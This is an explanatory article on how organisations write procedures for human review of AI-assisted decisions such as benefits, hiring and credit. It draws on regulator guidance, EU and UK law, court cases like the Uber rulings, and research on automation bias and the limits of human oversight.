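# Written procedures for human-AI decision making in organisations

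## What a written procedure for human-AI work contains

A standard operating procedure is a written, approved set of steps that staff must follow for a recurring task. Laboratories, airlines, drug manufacturers and public offices all use them. Organisations now also write them for decisions that staff make with the help of AI, such as those on loans, benefits, diagnoses or job applications. These procedures cover what the person and the software each do, when the person must step in, how staff train, and how to check whether the arrangement works.

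The US Environmental Protection Agency wrote its guide to written procedures, EPA (2001), for laboratory and field work, where two teams can follow the same published method and get different results because each has adjusted it slightly. The agency wants the people who do the work to write the steps, in enough detail that someone with limited experience can carry them out unsupervised. Somebody other than the writer should test the draft. A supervisor and a quality officer then sign it, and it carries a revision number and the date of its last review. The purpose is uniformity, which is also central to the clinical trials definition reproduced by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals: "Detailed, documented instructions to achieve uniformity of the performance of a specific activity." The EPA warns that even the best-written procedure fails if staff do not follow it, so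 management, preferably the direct supervisor, has to reinforce its use.

In *Policies and procedures*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes a policy, which sets out the rules, the reasons for them and the people they bind, from a procedure, which gives directions for carrying out those rules. On ownership, for instance, the policy names the person responsible, while the procedure lists the checks that person makes, how often, and how to record and sign them off. Similarly, a policy might say that a caseworker reviews every refusal. The procedure would specify which caseworker does the review, which papers they have open, when the review is due and what power they have to disagree.

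Lee, Kong and Lee (2024), in *Trio of human, old and new copilots*, group four failings of written procedures under the name "standardization trap": fixed steps do not fit unprecedented events, competing manuals confuse their users, staff remember the steps but forget the reasons, and a manual that nobody has absorbed changes nothing. Their argument is conceptual and relies partly on scenes from two films, but the point about forgotten reasons applies directly to AI. A reviewer who ticks a box marked "AI output checked" without knowing what errors to look for follows the procedure without achieving its purpose.

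### What changes when one party is an AI system

It is harder to write steps for using an AI system than for using an instrument that gives consistent readings, such as a laboratory thermometer, because the AI system's outputs are probabilistic. A system that predicts eligibility from past cases is right about most applicants and wrong about some, and its wrong answers can look just like its right ones. Systems that run on large language models may also give different answers when given the same file twice.

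In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured how often an AI changes its answer when it receives the same request again. Suzuki prepared 70 requests, each asking whether a medical device's public documents met a particular requirement. Identical copies of each request went to 14 commercial deployments (one model reached through one provider's service) five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request, and the least stable did so on 18 of the 70 within a single day. One file was judged "Satisfied" on one run, "Not satisfied" on the next and "Cannot determine" on the other three. The quoted evidence changed more often than the verdicts. One deployment changed its verdict on 11 requests and the passages it cited on 23. Two colleagues who submit the same file on the same day may therefore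 be checking different arguments. Suzuki did not try to establish which verdicts were right.

Repeatability depended on how the operator ran the model. On Suzuki's own server, a freely downloadable model gave the same output each time it received the same request, across 700 runs of the 70 requests. This was under a setting that stops requests in the same batch from affecting one another's results. With the setting off and eight senders at once, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict varied on five. An office's records therefore need to include the model's version, how staff access it and its settings, because the name alone does not identify what the office tested.

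Performance also drifts when applicants, documents or rules stop resembling the cases from which the system learned, or when the vendor changes the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST. They consider monitoring after release necessary because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. They divide it into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays consistent, how well it serves its users, security, legal compliance, and effects on society. They consider the methods immature. The unsolved problems they list include detecting drift and tracking feedback loops, in which AI outputs shape human decisions and those decisions then shape the AI or later human judgement.

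Drug manufacturing still has an open dispute over whether a procedure should include such a component at all. A 2025 draft by medicines inspectors, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, excluded from critical steps any model that might give different answers to identical inputs or that keeps learning in use. This ruled out large language models for those steps. A consultation then brought signs of support for allowing them, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reconsider. *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA's notice of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists questions for experts about which safeguards could make these models acceptable and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. Suzuki's server experiment weakens the case for banning models by type, because the same language model was repeatable or not depending on how the operator ran it. The experiment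 doesn't settle whether such a model is accurate, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Roles and terms

An AI-augmented decision is one that a person makes, or answers for, after an AI system has supplied a score, a recommendation or a draft. The reviewer is the person who must check that output before it takes effect, and an override is the reviewer's decision to depart from it. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and steps in when needed. Usage varies. Annex 22, for example, applies "human-in-the-loop" to any model whose output a human operator uses in making a decision.

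Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and neglect evidence against it. Because of this bias, a person's signature at the end of a process may mean little. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's assessment of whether a suspect would reoffend. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone and to design their oversight accordingly. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of bias, since officers should agree with a correct assessment. Effective oversight depends on whether they would notice an incorrect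 one.

### A template for the parts

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such a procedure, developed from a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate work in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene, and judges the result by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

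The template has two layers. The task layer covers the work's goals and risks, the AI system and its known ways of failing, the people who use it and how much discretion they have, and the rules and reporting lines around them. The oversight layer has parallel headings for the purpose of oversight, the tools for it, the overseers and their authority, and their reporting channels.

Overseers repeat four steps: monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For example, a radiologist might notice that an AI tool has flagged a haemorrhage that is not on the scan, judge that the false alarm endangers the patient, decide to override it and rewrite the report. The process can fail at any step. Monitoring fails if the information overseers need is not on the screen, or if they overlook or misread it. Intervention fails if they lack the authority, skill or will to act, or if no workable action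 exists in the time available.

Gaube and colleagues apply the same cycle at three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, ideally before they do harm. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases, over days or weeks, and may lead to retraining the AI or redesigning the job. Compliance oversight deals with legal and contractual duties. One person can hold more than one role. For example, the radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it.

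The team filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Transcription is the known weak point because poor sound causes errors that can lower the score. These errors are more common when the applicant's first language is not English.

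| Level | Overseer | What the overseer watches | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, sound quality and accent, applicant by applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks; shifts in scores between groups | Warn the other levels; stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officers | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Warn the other levels; stop the scoring; suggest fixes |

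When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two formally designated overseers, since each can assume that the other is dealing with a problem. The completed form lets both the technician and the compliance officers stop the scoring, but it sets no figure at which either must act, leaving the timing to their training, duties and discretion. The hiring manager also has conflicting duties, answering to a group leader for filling posts quickly while having to slow down and doubt the score.

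The team recommends clearer role definitions and firmer accountability. The exercise is modest evidence because co-authors completed the forms themselves. It indicates that people can use the template and that doing so reveals gaps. It did not test whether organisations that adopt the template catch more errors.

### An invented example: the benefits office

An imaginary benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week. An AI system processes each application with its supporting papers and recommends whether to grant or refuse it. The system is wrong in 5% of cases, about 50 a week, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A first draft of the office's procedure might read as follows.

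1. Purpose and limits. The AI system recommends grant or refuse on new applications. It does not decide, and the office does not use it for appeals. Where income records conflict with the declared income, or an applicant reports hardship without papers to prove it, the system makes no recommendation and the file goes straight to a caseworker.
2. Roles. The caseworker who holds the file is its reviewer. One named team leader monitors patterns across cases. One named compliance officer examines complaints of unfair treatment. Each has a named deputy.
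3. Decision steps. The reviewer opens the application and the recommendation together, compares the reasons for the recommendation with the papers, decides, and signs. No decision takes effect without a signature. No reviewer takes more files in a day than the office's set maximum.
4. Override and escalation. The reviewer may override any recommendation without asking permission. A reviewer who is unsure sends the file to the team leader, who decides within two working days. Any reviewer who suspects a fault across many files may halt the system, without penalty. Only the team leader may restart it.
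5. Records. The log holds the recommendation exactly as the reviewer saw it, the version and settings of the AI system, the reviewer's decision, and the reason for any override.
6. Training. Before their first review, caseworkers learn where the system fails, practise on past failures and study automation bias. At set intervals they decide a batch of files without the AI.
7. Monitoring. Each week the team leader draws a sample of decisions, grants as well as refusals, and a second caseworker decides them afresh. The office also places test cases, files with known answers, in reviewers' queues. If errors pass a set limit, the team leader halts the system.
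8. Revision. The team leader reviews the procedure with the caseworkers every six months, and also whenever the vendor changes the model, the benefit rules change or the weekly sample points to drift.

Much of this comes from the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions. It is the source for the workload limit, the power to halt the system without reprisal, testing staff without the AI, and the rule that a change to the system also requires a review of the oversight arrangements. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. Test cases resemble the performance samples that EPA guidance has long called for in laboratories, along with limits on the results and set actions for when a result falls outside them.

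The draft gives no baseline for judging a 5% error rate, because the office has not recorded how often its caseworkers erred before the AI was introduced. Annex 22 would require that figure, since it requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Where a human operator makes the final decision, it allows for lighter testing of the model if its outputs are consistently checked, perhaps every one. The EDPS, by contrast, considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm to have a design fault, and says it should not be used until the fault is fixed. Its checklist gives no figure for "frequent", so the benefits office would have to decide whether 50 wrong recommendations a week is too many for any reviewer to correct.

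Clause 3 raises the harder choice of whether to require a second reviewer. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently. At this office, a second reviewer for every file would turn 1,000 reviews a week into 2,000. It might also bring back the problem from the hiring case, with each reviewer relying on the other. The checklist partly addresses this by having the two work independently and a documented tie-breaker settle their disagreements, but it does less to prevent both from approving the same wrong recommendation. The right to override in clause 4 also helps little if the daily maximum in clause 3, which the draft leaves blank, allows only a few minutes per file.

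Researchers disagree about which clauses matter most. Supporters of case-by-case review say a trained person with time and authority should check each decision before it reaches the applicant. Those who favour organisational accountability want the office to show that the whole arrangement works, instead of blaming the caseworker who signed. Others would divide the work, using a written routing rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the AI. Supporters of joint design want caseworkers to shape both the system and the procedure, since they know the work.

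Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, and do they catch more if they decide before seeing its answer? Does training help, and do skills survive years of assisted work? Can an office tell real review from routine approval? Do staff corrections improve the AI or make it less accurate? AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, work faster than any caseworker. Can people still approve their actions one by one?

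## The case for a trained reviewer who checks each decision

Case-by-case review has strong support in law. The EU legislature and data protection authorities want a competent person to check software's decisions before they affect people. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber for letting software shut off drivers' accounts. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

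### What a person can add

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already argued at length that algorithms reflect general patterns, while a person attends to the circumstances of one case. Fraud software may flag a very large sum that results from a misplaced comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the applicant's address is protected. A monitoring system may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. To correct these mistakes, the reviewer needs only one fact that the software lacks, or some experience of how people fill in forms.

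A reviewer can also hear from the applicant. At the imaginary benefits office, a caseworker who sees an odd income figure could phone the applicant and learn that an employer had paid two months' wages at once. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to make such inquiries, within limits. A request for more information can burden the person asked, and data protection law restricts what an office may collect.

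A reviewer who checks a recommendation before it takes effect can also prevent harm, which is why the EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind. Sampling finished decisions costs less, but the harm may already have happened, and nobody checks the cases outside the sample. Suppose the benefits office dropped its reviewers and had a caseworker examine a random 10% of the week's 1,000 decisions. On average, the sample would contain five of the 50 wrong ones. The other 45 applicants would have to notice the error themselves and appeal. Reviewing every file gives all 50 a chance of correction, although that chance depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

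The case for a reviewer also depends on whether the reviewer has anything to add. Under the Dutch draft, organisations ask whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. A caseworker who sees only the fields the system has already processed can spot a typing error or weigh the facts differently, but knows nothing more about the applicant's circumstances. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which further facts matter.

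The authority doesn't assume that people judge better than algorithms. Reviewers have biases of their own, and some distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are, a tendency called algorithmic aversion. Human judgement is also harder to defend against a numerical score. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learns that software has scored the candidate's cover letter 9 for leadership. The interviewer may give way because they have only an impression to set against the score.

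### Four conditions and the clauses they imply

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues identify four conditions that human oversight must meet to be effective. The EDPS builds its own advice on them. The system has to give the reviewer a means of intervening. The reviewer needs the information to understand and evaluate the output, and must be free to override it when appropriate. The reviewer also needs "fitting intentions", which means a commitment to reducing risk while considering the interests of everyone involved. All four are necessary, so a procedure that secures three of them still falls short. For the benefits office, they might become these clauses:

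1. Power to intervene. The screen offers "accept", "change" and "refer" with equal prominence. The reviewer can correct data that the system has misread.
2. Access to information. The reviewer sees the whole application, the main reasons for the recommendation and a list of the system's known weak points. The reviewer may contact the applicant.
3. Freedom to act. The job description states that the reviewer may override the system. Managers set no target for agreement with it. Reviewers do no other work during a review shift. When files exceed the daily maximum, the team leader finds more staff or lets the decisions wait.
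4. Fitting intentions. The reviewer's task is to reach the correct decision under the benefit rules. Appraisals do not count money saved, claims refused or files closed.

Clause 1 is worth writing down, even if it may look obvious, because a reviewer can spot an error and be unable to correct it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been told how to change the record. Groups at a higher level can also lack the power to change things. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied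 the algorithm.

A reviewer can learn little from a risk score of 0.5 without knowing its basis and how it compares with other scores, but no one can take in hundreds of data points. Showing a score in red can also suggest guilt before the reviewer has opened the file. The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level for each output and the reasons for it. For high-stakes decisions, it sees clear advantages in models simple enough for a person to follow, such as decision trees, over complex ones that need separate software to explain them.

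Such explanations can make decisions worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation shows how the system reached its answer but may not reveal that the system handles that kind of case badly, which is why clause 2 includes a list of weak points. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to use the information. The Dutch draft has organisations ask whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. Where nobody knows both the subject and the software well enough, it suggests using a team.

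Reviewers who have formal authority to change a decision may still be discouraged from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Client advisers had the authority to change a category but rarely did. They had heavy workloads and little guidance, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. According to the Dutch draft, the staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check their corrections and they would have to explain them.

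The Polish experience shows a fault in the benefits office's first draft, which required caseworkers to give a reason for overriding the system but not for accepting its output. Disagreeing with the system therefore took more work than agreeing, and left the caseworker more exposed. Requiring a short reason either way would remove the difference. The Dutch authority's suggested training already includes teaching reviewers to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it.

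Reviewers also need time to decide freely, and neither regulator gives a standard number of minutes. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. For the benefits office, choosing a review time is mainly a staffing decision. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 applications a week takes about 333 hours, the work of nine or ten caseworkers on 35-hour weeks. At five minutes a file, two or three caseworkers could do it. An office that bought the system to save money will be tempted to allow only five minutes.

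Working conditions also affect the quality of review. The EDPS treats stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours as the basis of effective oversight. It cites social media moderators, who often work for subcontractors and have seconds to judge violent or abusive material, frequently without counselling. The EDPS checklist also includes rotating reviewers between tasks, so that they do not fall into habit, and required "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

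Clause 4 is the hardest to enforce because nobody can inspect an intention, but employers can change what they reward. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. The EDPS concludes that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

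The EDPS also describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A clause telling reviewers to be fair is therefore unlikely to do much if the employer's targets conflict with fairness, which is why clause 4 deals mainly with appraisals.

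### What the law requires

The law already requires some of these conditions, or soon will. The main rules in the EU and the UK apply to different organisations and start at different times.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | 2018 |
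| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider of a high-risk system | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation that uses the system | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; retention of logs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
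| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation that makes the decision | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement; stricter limits where these use sensitive data | 2026 |

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, human reviewers have two functions. A reviewer who plays a meaningful part before the decision keeps it outside the prohibition in Article 22. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits a fully automated decision, a reviewer may come in afterwards, because the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The benefits office uses caseworkers before the decision, so its legal position depends on whether their part is meaningful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be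 more than "a token gesture".

The EU Court of Justice made the rule stricter in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. According to a government letter published by the upper house of the Dutch parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the court ruled that if the decision on an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, it counts as automated decision-making even when a person makes the final decision. Article 22 therefore still applies when a person merely signs the decision, and the office has to be able to show that something besides the score could have changed the result.

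The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced its final guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), but did not settle when the outcome of a process counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone "significantly". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that this would let an organisation decide by automated means alone even where a person could have made the decision.

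The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to build in the means of oversight, including a way to stop the system. Article 26 requires the user to assign people with the competence and authority to use those means. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

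Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for public benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards caused part of the delay. A supplier that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for AI suppliers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were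 still in development. An office writing its procedure now can read the duties in the Act but has no finished EU standard for how much oversight is enough.

UK law has moved away from a general prohibition on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Organisations may now automate most decisions that have significant effects if they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face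 stricter limits. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

Prior review is therefore less legally necessary in the UK than under the current EU rule. A British lender could automate its loan decisions and have reviewers check only those that applicants contest. Supporters of case-by-case review would reply that this relies on applicants to object, when they may not know that software made the decision. PPC Land reports Dutch survey research in which nearly two in five residents didn't know of their right to human intervention.

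### How courts and regulators judge a review

The clearest judicial test of a reviewer's role is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 4 April 2023 on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff on its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, records that the drivers had no personal contact with the company and no hearing. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

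The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, notes that this overturned the lower court's view. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, adds that the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

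Uber lost this point because it could not show that its review team's work had affected the outcome. The benefits office would have the same problem if its log contained only signatures. The log should also show which papers the caseworker opened, whether they contacted the applicant, and what they changed. A court could examine these records, although even a good log cannot prove that the caseworker thought carefully.

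The better-known fine of August 2026, nearly €825 million, is less useful as a guide to the quality of review. It followed complaints by 171 French drivers and covered conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, says these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not need to decide how much review would have been enough. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, with no final court decision as of October 2026.

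In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026), a compliance consultant, argues that under the GDPR the duty of human review stays with whoever decides about the person, even if they bought the software. A contract can make the vendor responsible for logs and accuracy tests, but it cannot make the vendor supply the buyer's reviewer. Hennis proposes checking whether reviewers have authority, reasons and capacity. Part of the authority test is whether reviewers depart from the system often enough to show that they can. That part is doubtful as a general rule, because reviewers of a very accurate system should seldom depart from it. Test cases would show more directly whether reviewers can depart from the system.

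The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position to the Amsterdam court in its report on AI regulation of 14 September 2026. It concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view rather than simply repeat the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, accepts this and adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, also argues that applicants need to know that AI played a part, receive reasons and have somewhere to challenge the decision. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, but they fit the new statutory phrase, which courts have yet to develop.

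Public bodies in England have an older duty that applies with or without AI. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords ruled that a minister had acted unlawfully in ordering a local council to go ahead with a reorganisation of its schools. Lawyers now trace the "Tameside duty" to Lord Diplock's speech in that case. It requires a public decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Courts largely let the decision-maker choose how far to inquire, and intervene only if the inquiry was unreasonably limited.

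In the benefits office, the duty concerns the caseworker's inquiries more than the software. The caseworker should ask whether the applicant meets the conditions for the benefit, not only whether the recommendation looks plausible. If the papers contain an obvious gap and the caseworker signs without following it up, the applicant may have grounds for challenge even if the AI system worked as designed. The duty does not require a telephone call in every case, and it does not apply to private employers or lenders. But it gives a public office a good reason to state in its procedure that reviewers have the power to make inquiries, and to allow time for them.

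### Oregon's two-page form

A working document can be much shorter than this. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026) is two pages long. It requires documentation, for each use of AI, of what a reviewer must check, who may check it and who gives final approval. Logging reviews and auditing the log are optional. An existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is often enough.

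The form's worked example is a low-risk internal use. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, especially names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy citations and conclusions. For repetitive work such as converting scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be comfortable taking responsibility if it is wrong.

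Oregon's form tells reviewers where to look, which is better than a box marked "AI output checked". It also asks for clear citations and traceable sources, which helps with access to information. The other conditions are covered in less detail. Override, appeal and shutdown appear only in a closing list that links the form to a federal risk framework, and the form does not cover workload, review time or protection from reprisal. For higher-risk uses, it calls for more detailed review requirements and "concrete mitigations and safeguards", but leaves the agency to work out what these are. That is reasonable for an internal memo, but a benefits office using the form would still have to write most of its procedure.

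Oregon's final check also puts the reviewer's name on the result, and some reviewers will read more carefully because of it. Others may do what the Polish advisers did and avoid going against the system, since an error they share with the software is easier to explain than one of their own. The EDPS checklist instead calls for organisations to analyse the underlying causes of each failure and use the lessons in training and in changes to the system and the organisation.

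### The EDPS's own warning

The EDPS supports human oversight but warns in its 2025 paper that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions. It gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe or incorrect. The providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or a sufficient understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. Expecting a person to catch errors can also lead an organisation to test the system less thoroughly before use.

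The paper quotes an older and more fundamental objection from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". The objection is strongest where the person has the same data as the machine and less ability to process it. It is weaker at the benefits office, where a caseworker can read a letter that the system misunderstood or ask the applicant a question. A procedure that saves time by preventing caseworkers from doing these things also removes the best answer to Bainbridge's objection.

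Some faults need to be caught before a reviewer starts checking decisions, however well supported the reviewer is. If a system is scientifically unreliable or discriminates by design, the EDPS wants the organisation to reject it, and gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example. For other systems, it suggests institutional review before deployment, such as public evaluation and approval.

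## The case for holding the organisation to account instead of the reviewer

Ben Green argues that institutional review before deployment should be the main safeguard for government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. These policies depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, and Green concludes from the evidence that people cannot.

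*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, lists the failures that Green collected. Some reviewers approve whatever the system produces, while others depart from it in biased ways. Skills fade when software does most of the work, and Bainbridge's objection to having people monitor a system that outperforms them still applies.

Even when a requirement for human review fails in this way, an agency can rely on it to adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing the fault. If the tool then harms someone, the vendor can say that it only supplied advice, and the agency can blame the member of staff who signed. Green thinks the policies create a false sense of security and help both the vendor and the agency escape accountability. He does not blame the staff. In a comment to the Financial Times, quoted by the Ford School (2025), he pointed out that overseers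 have tight schedules and many cases.

The argument holds even if reviewers catch some errors. If caseworkers at the imaginary benefits office corrected half of the 50 wrong recommendations each week, 25 applicants a week would still get the wrong decision. The office would also have less reason to look for these errors, because its procedure requires a caseworker to check every file.

Green's alternative has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence to support any human oversight it proposes. The justification then goes to public review, and the agency may adopt the system only after democratic approval. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which critics have to show harm once the system is running.

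The benefits office could gather its evidence from 400 old applications for which it has established the correct outcomes. At a 5% error rate, the AI system would get 20 of them wrong. Caseworkers would review all 400 at their normal pace without knowing which 20. Suppose they corrected eight and wrongly changed four of the 380 good recommendations. The office would then have got 16 decisions wrong, or 4%, compared with 5% for the system alone. But if caseworkers without the system had got only 3% wrong, launching it would make decisions worse, however much time it saved. A real trial would need more than 20 wrong recommendations, because catching eight out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about a fifth to three-fifths.

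*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026), a talk on AI governance, goes further and argues against human oversight itself. Himmelreich argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus bound himself to the mast. This remedy depends on the AI being better than the person at the hard cases, and Green's trial would show whether it is.

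### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's first full case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so water drained out of the system. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because a routine test two days earlier had left a valve closed, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They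 concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic causes, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Plant managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves to save money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explaining it by their actions alone.

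Her article opens with a more recent death, in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person, alone in the car, as the last safeguard.

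A caseworker's signature can work the same way. It identifies someone who did not choose the AI system, set the daily maximum or decide what the screen displays. Crootof and colleagues note that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people who designed, bought or deployed the machine.

"Humans in the Loop" traces bad oversight rules to the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is inflexible and add a person to supply flexibility, without considering how the two will affect each other. The result may combine human slowness and bias with the algorithm's rigidity.

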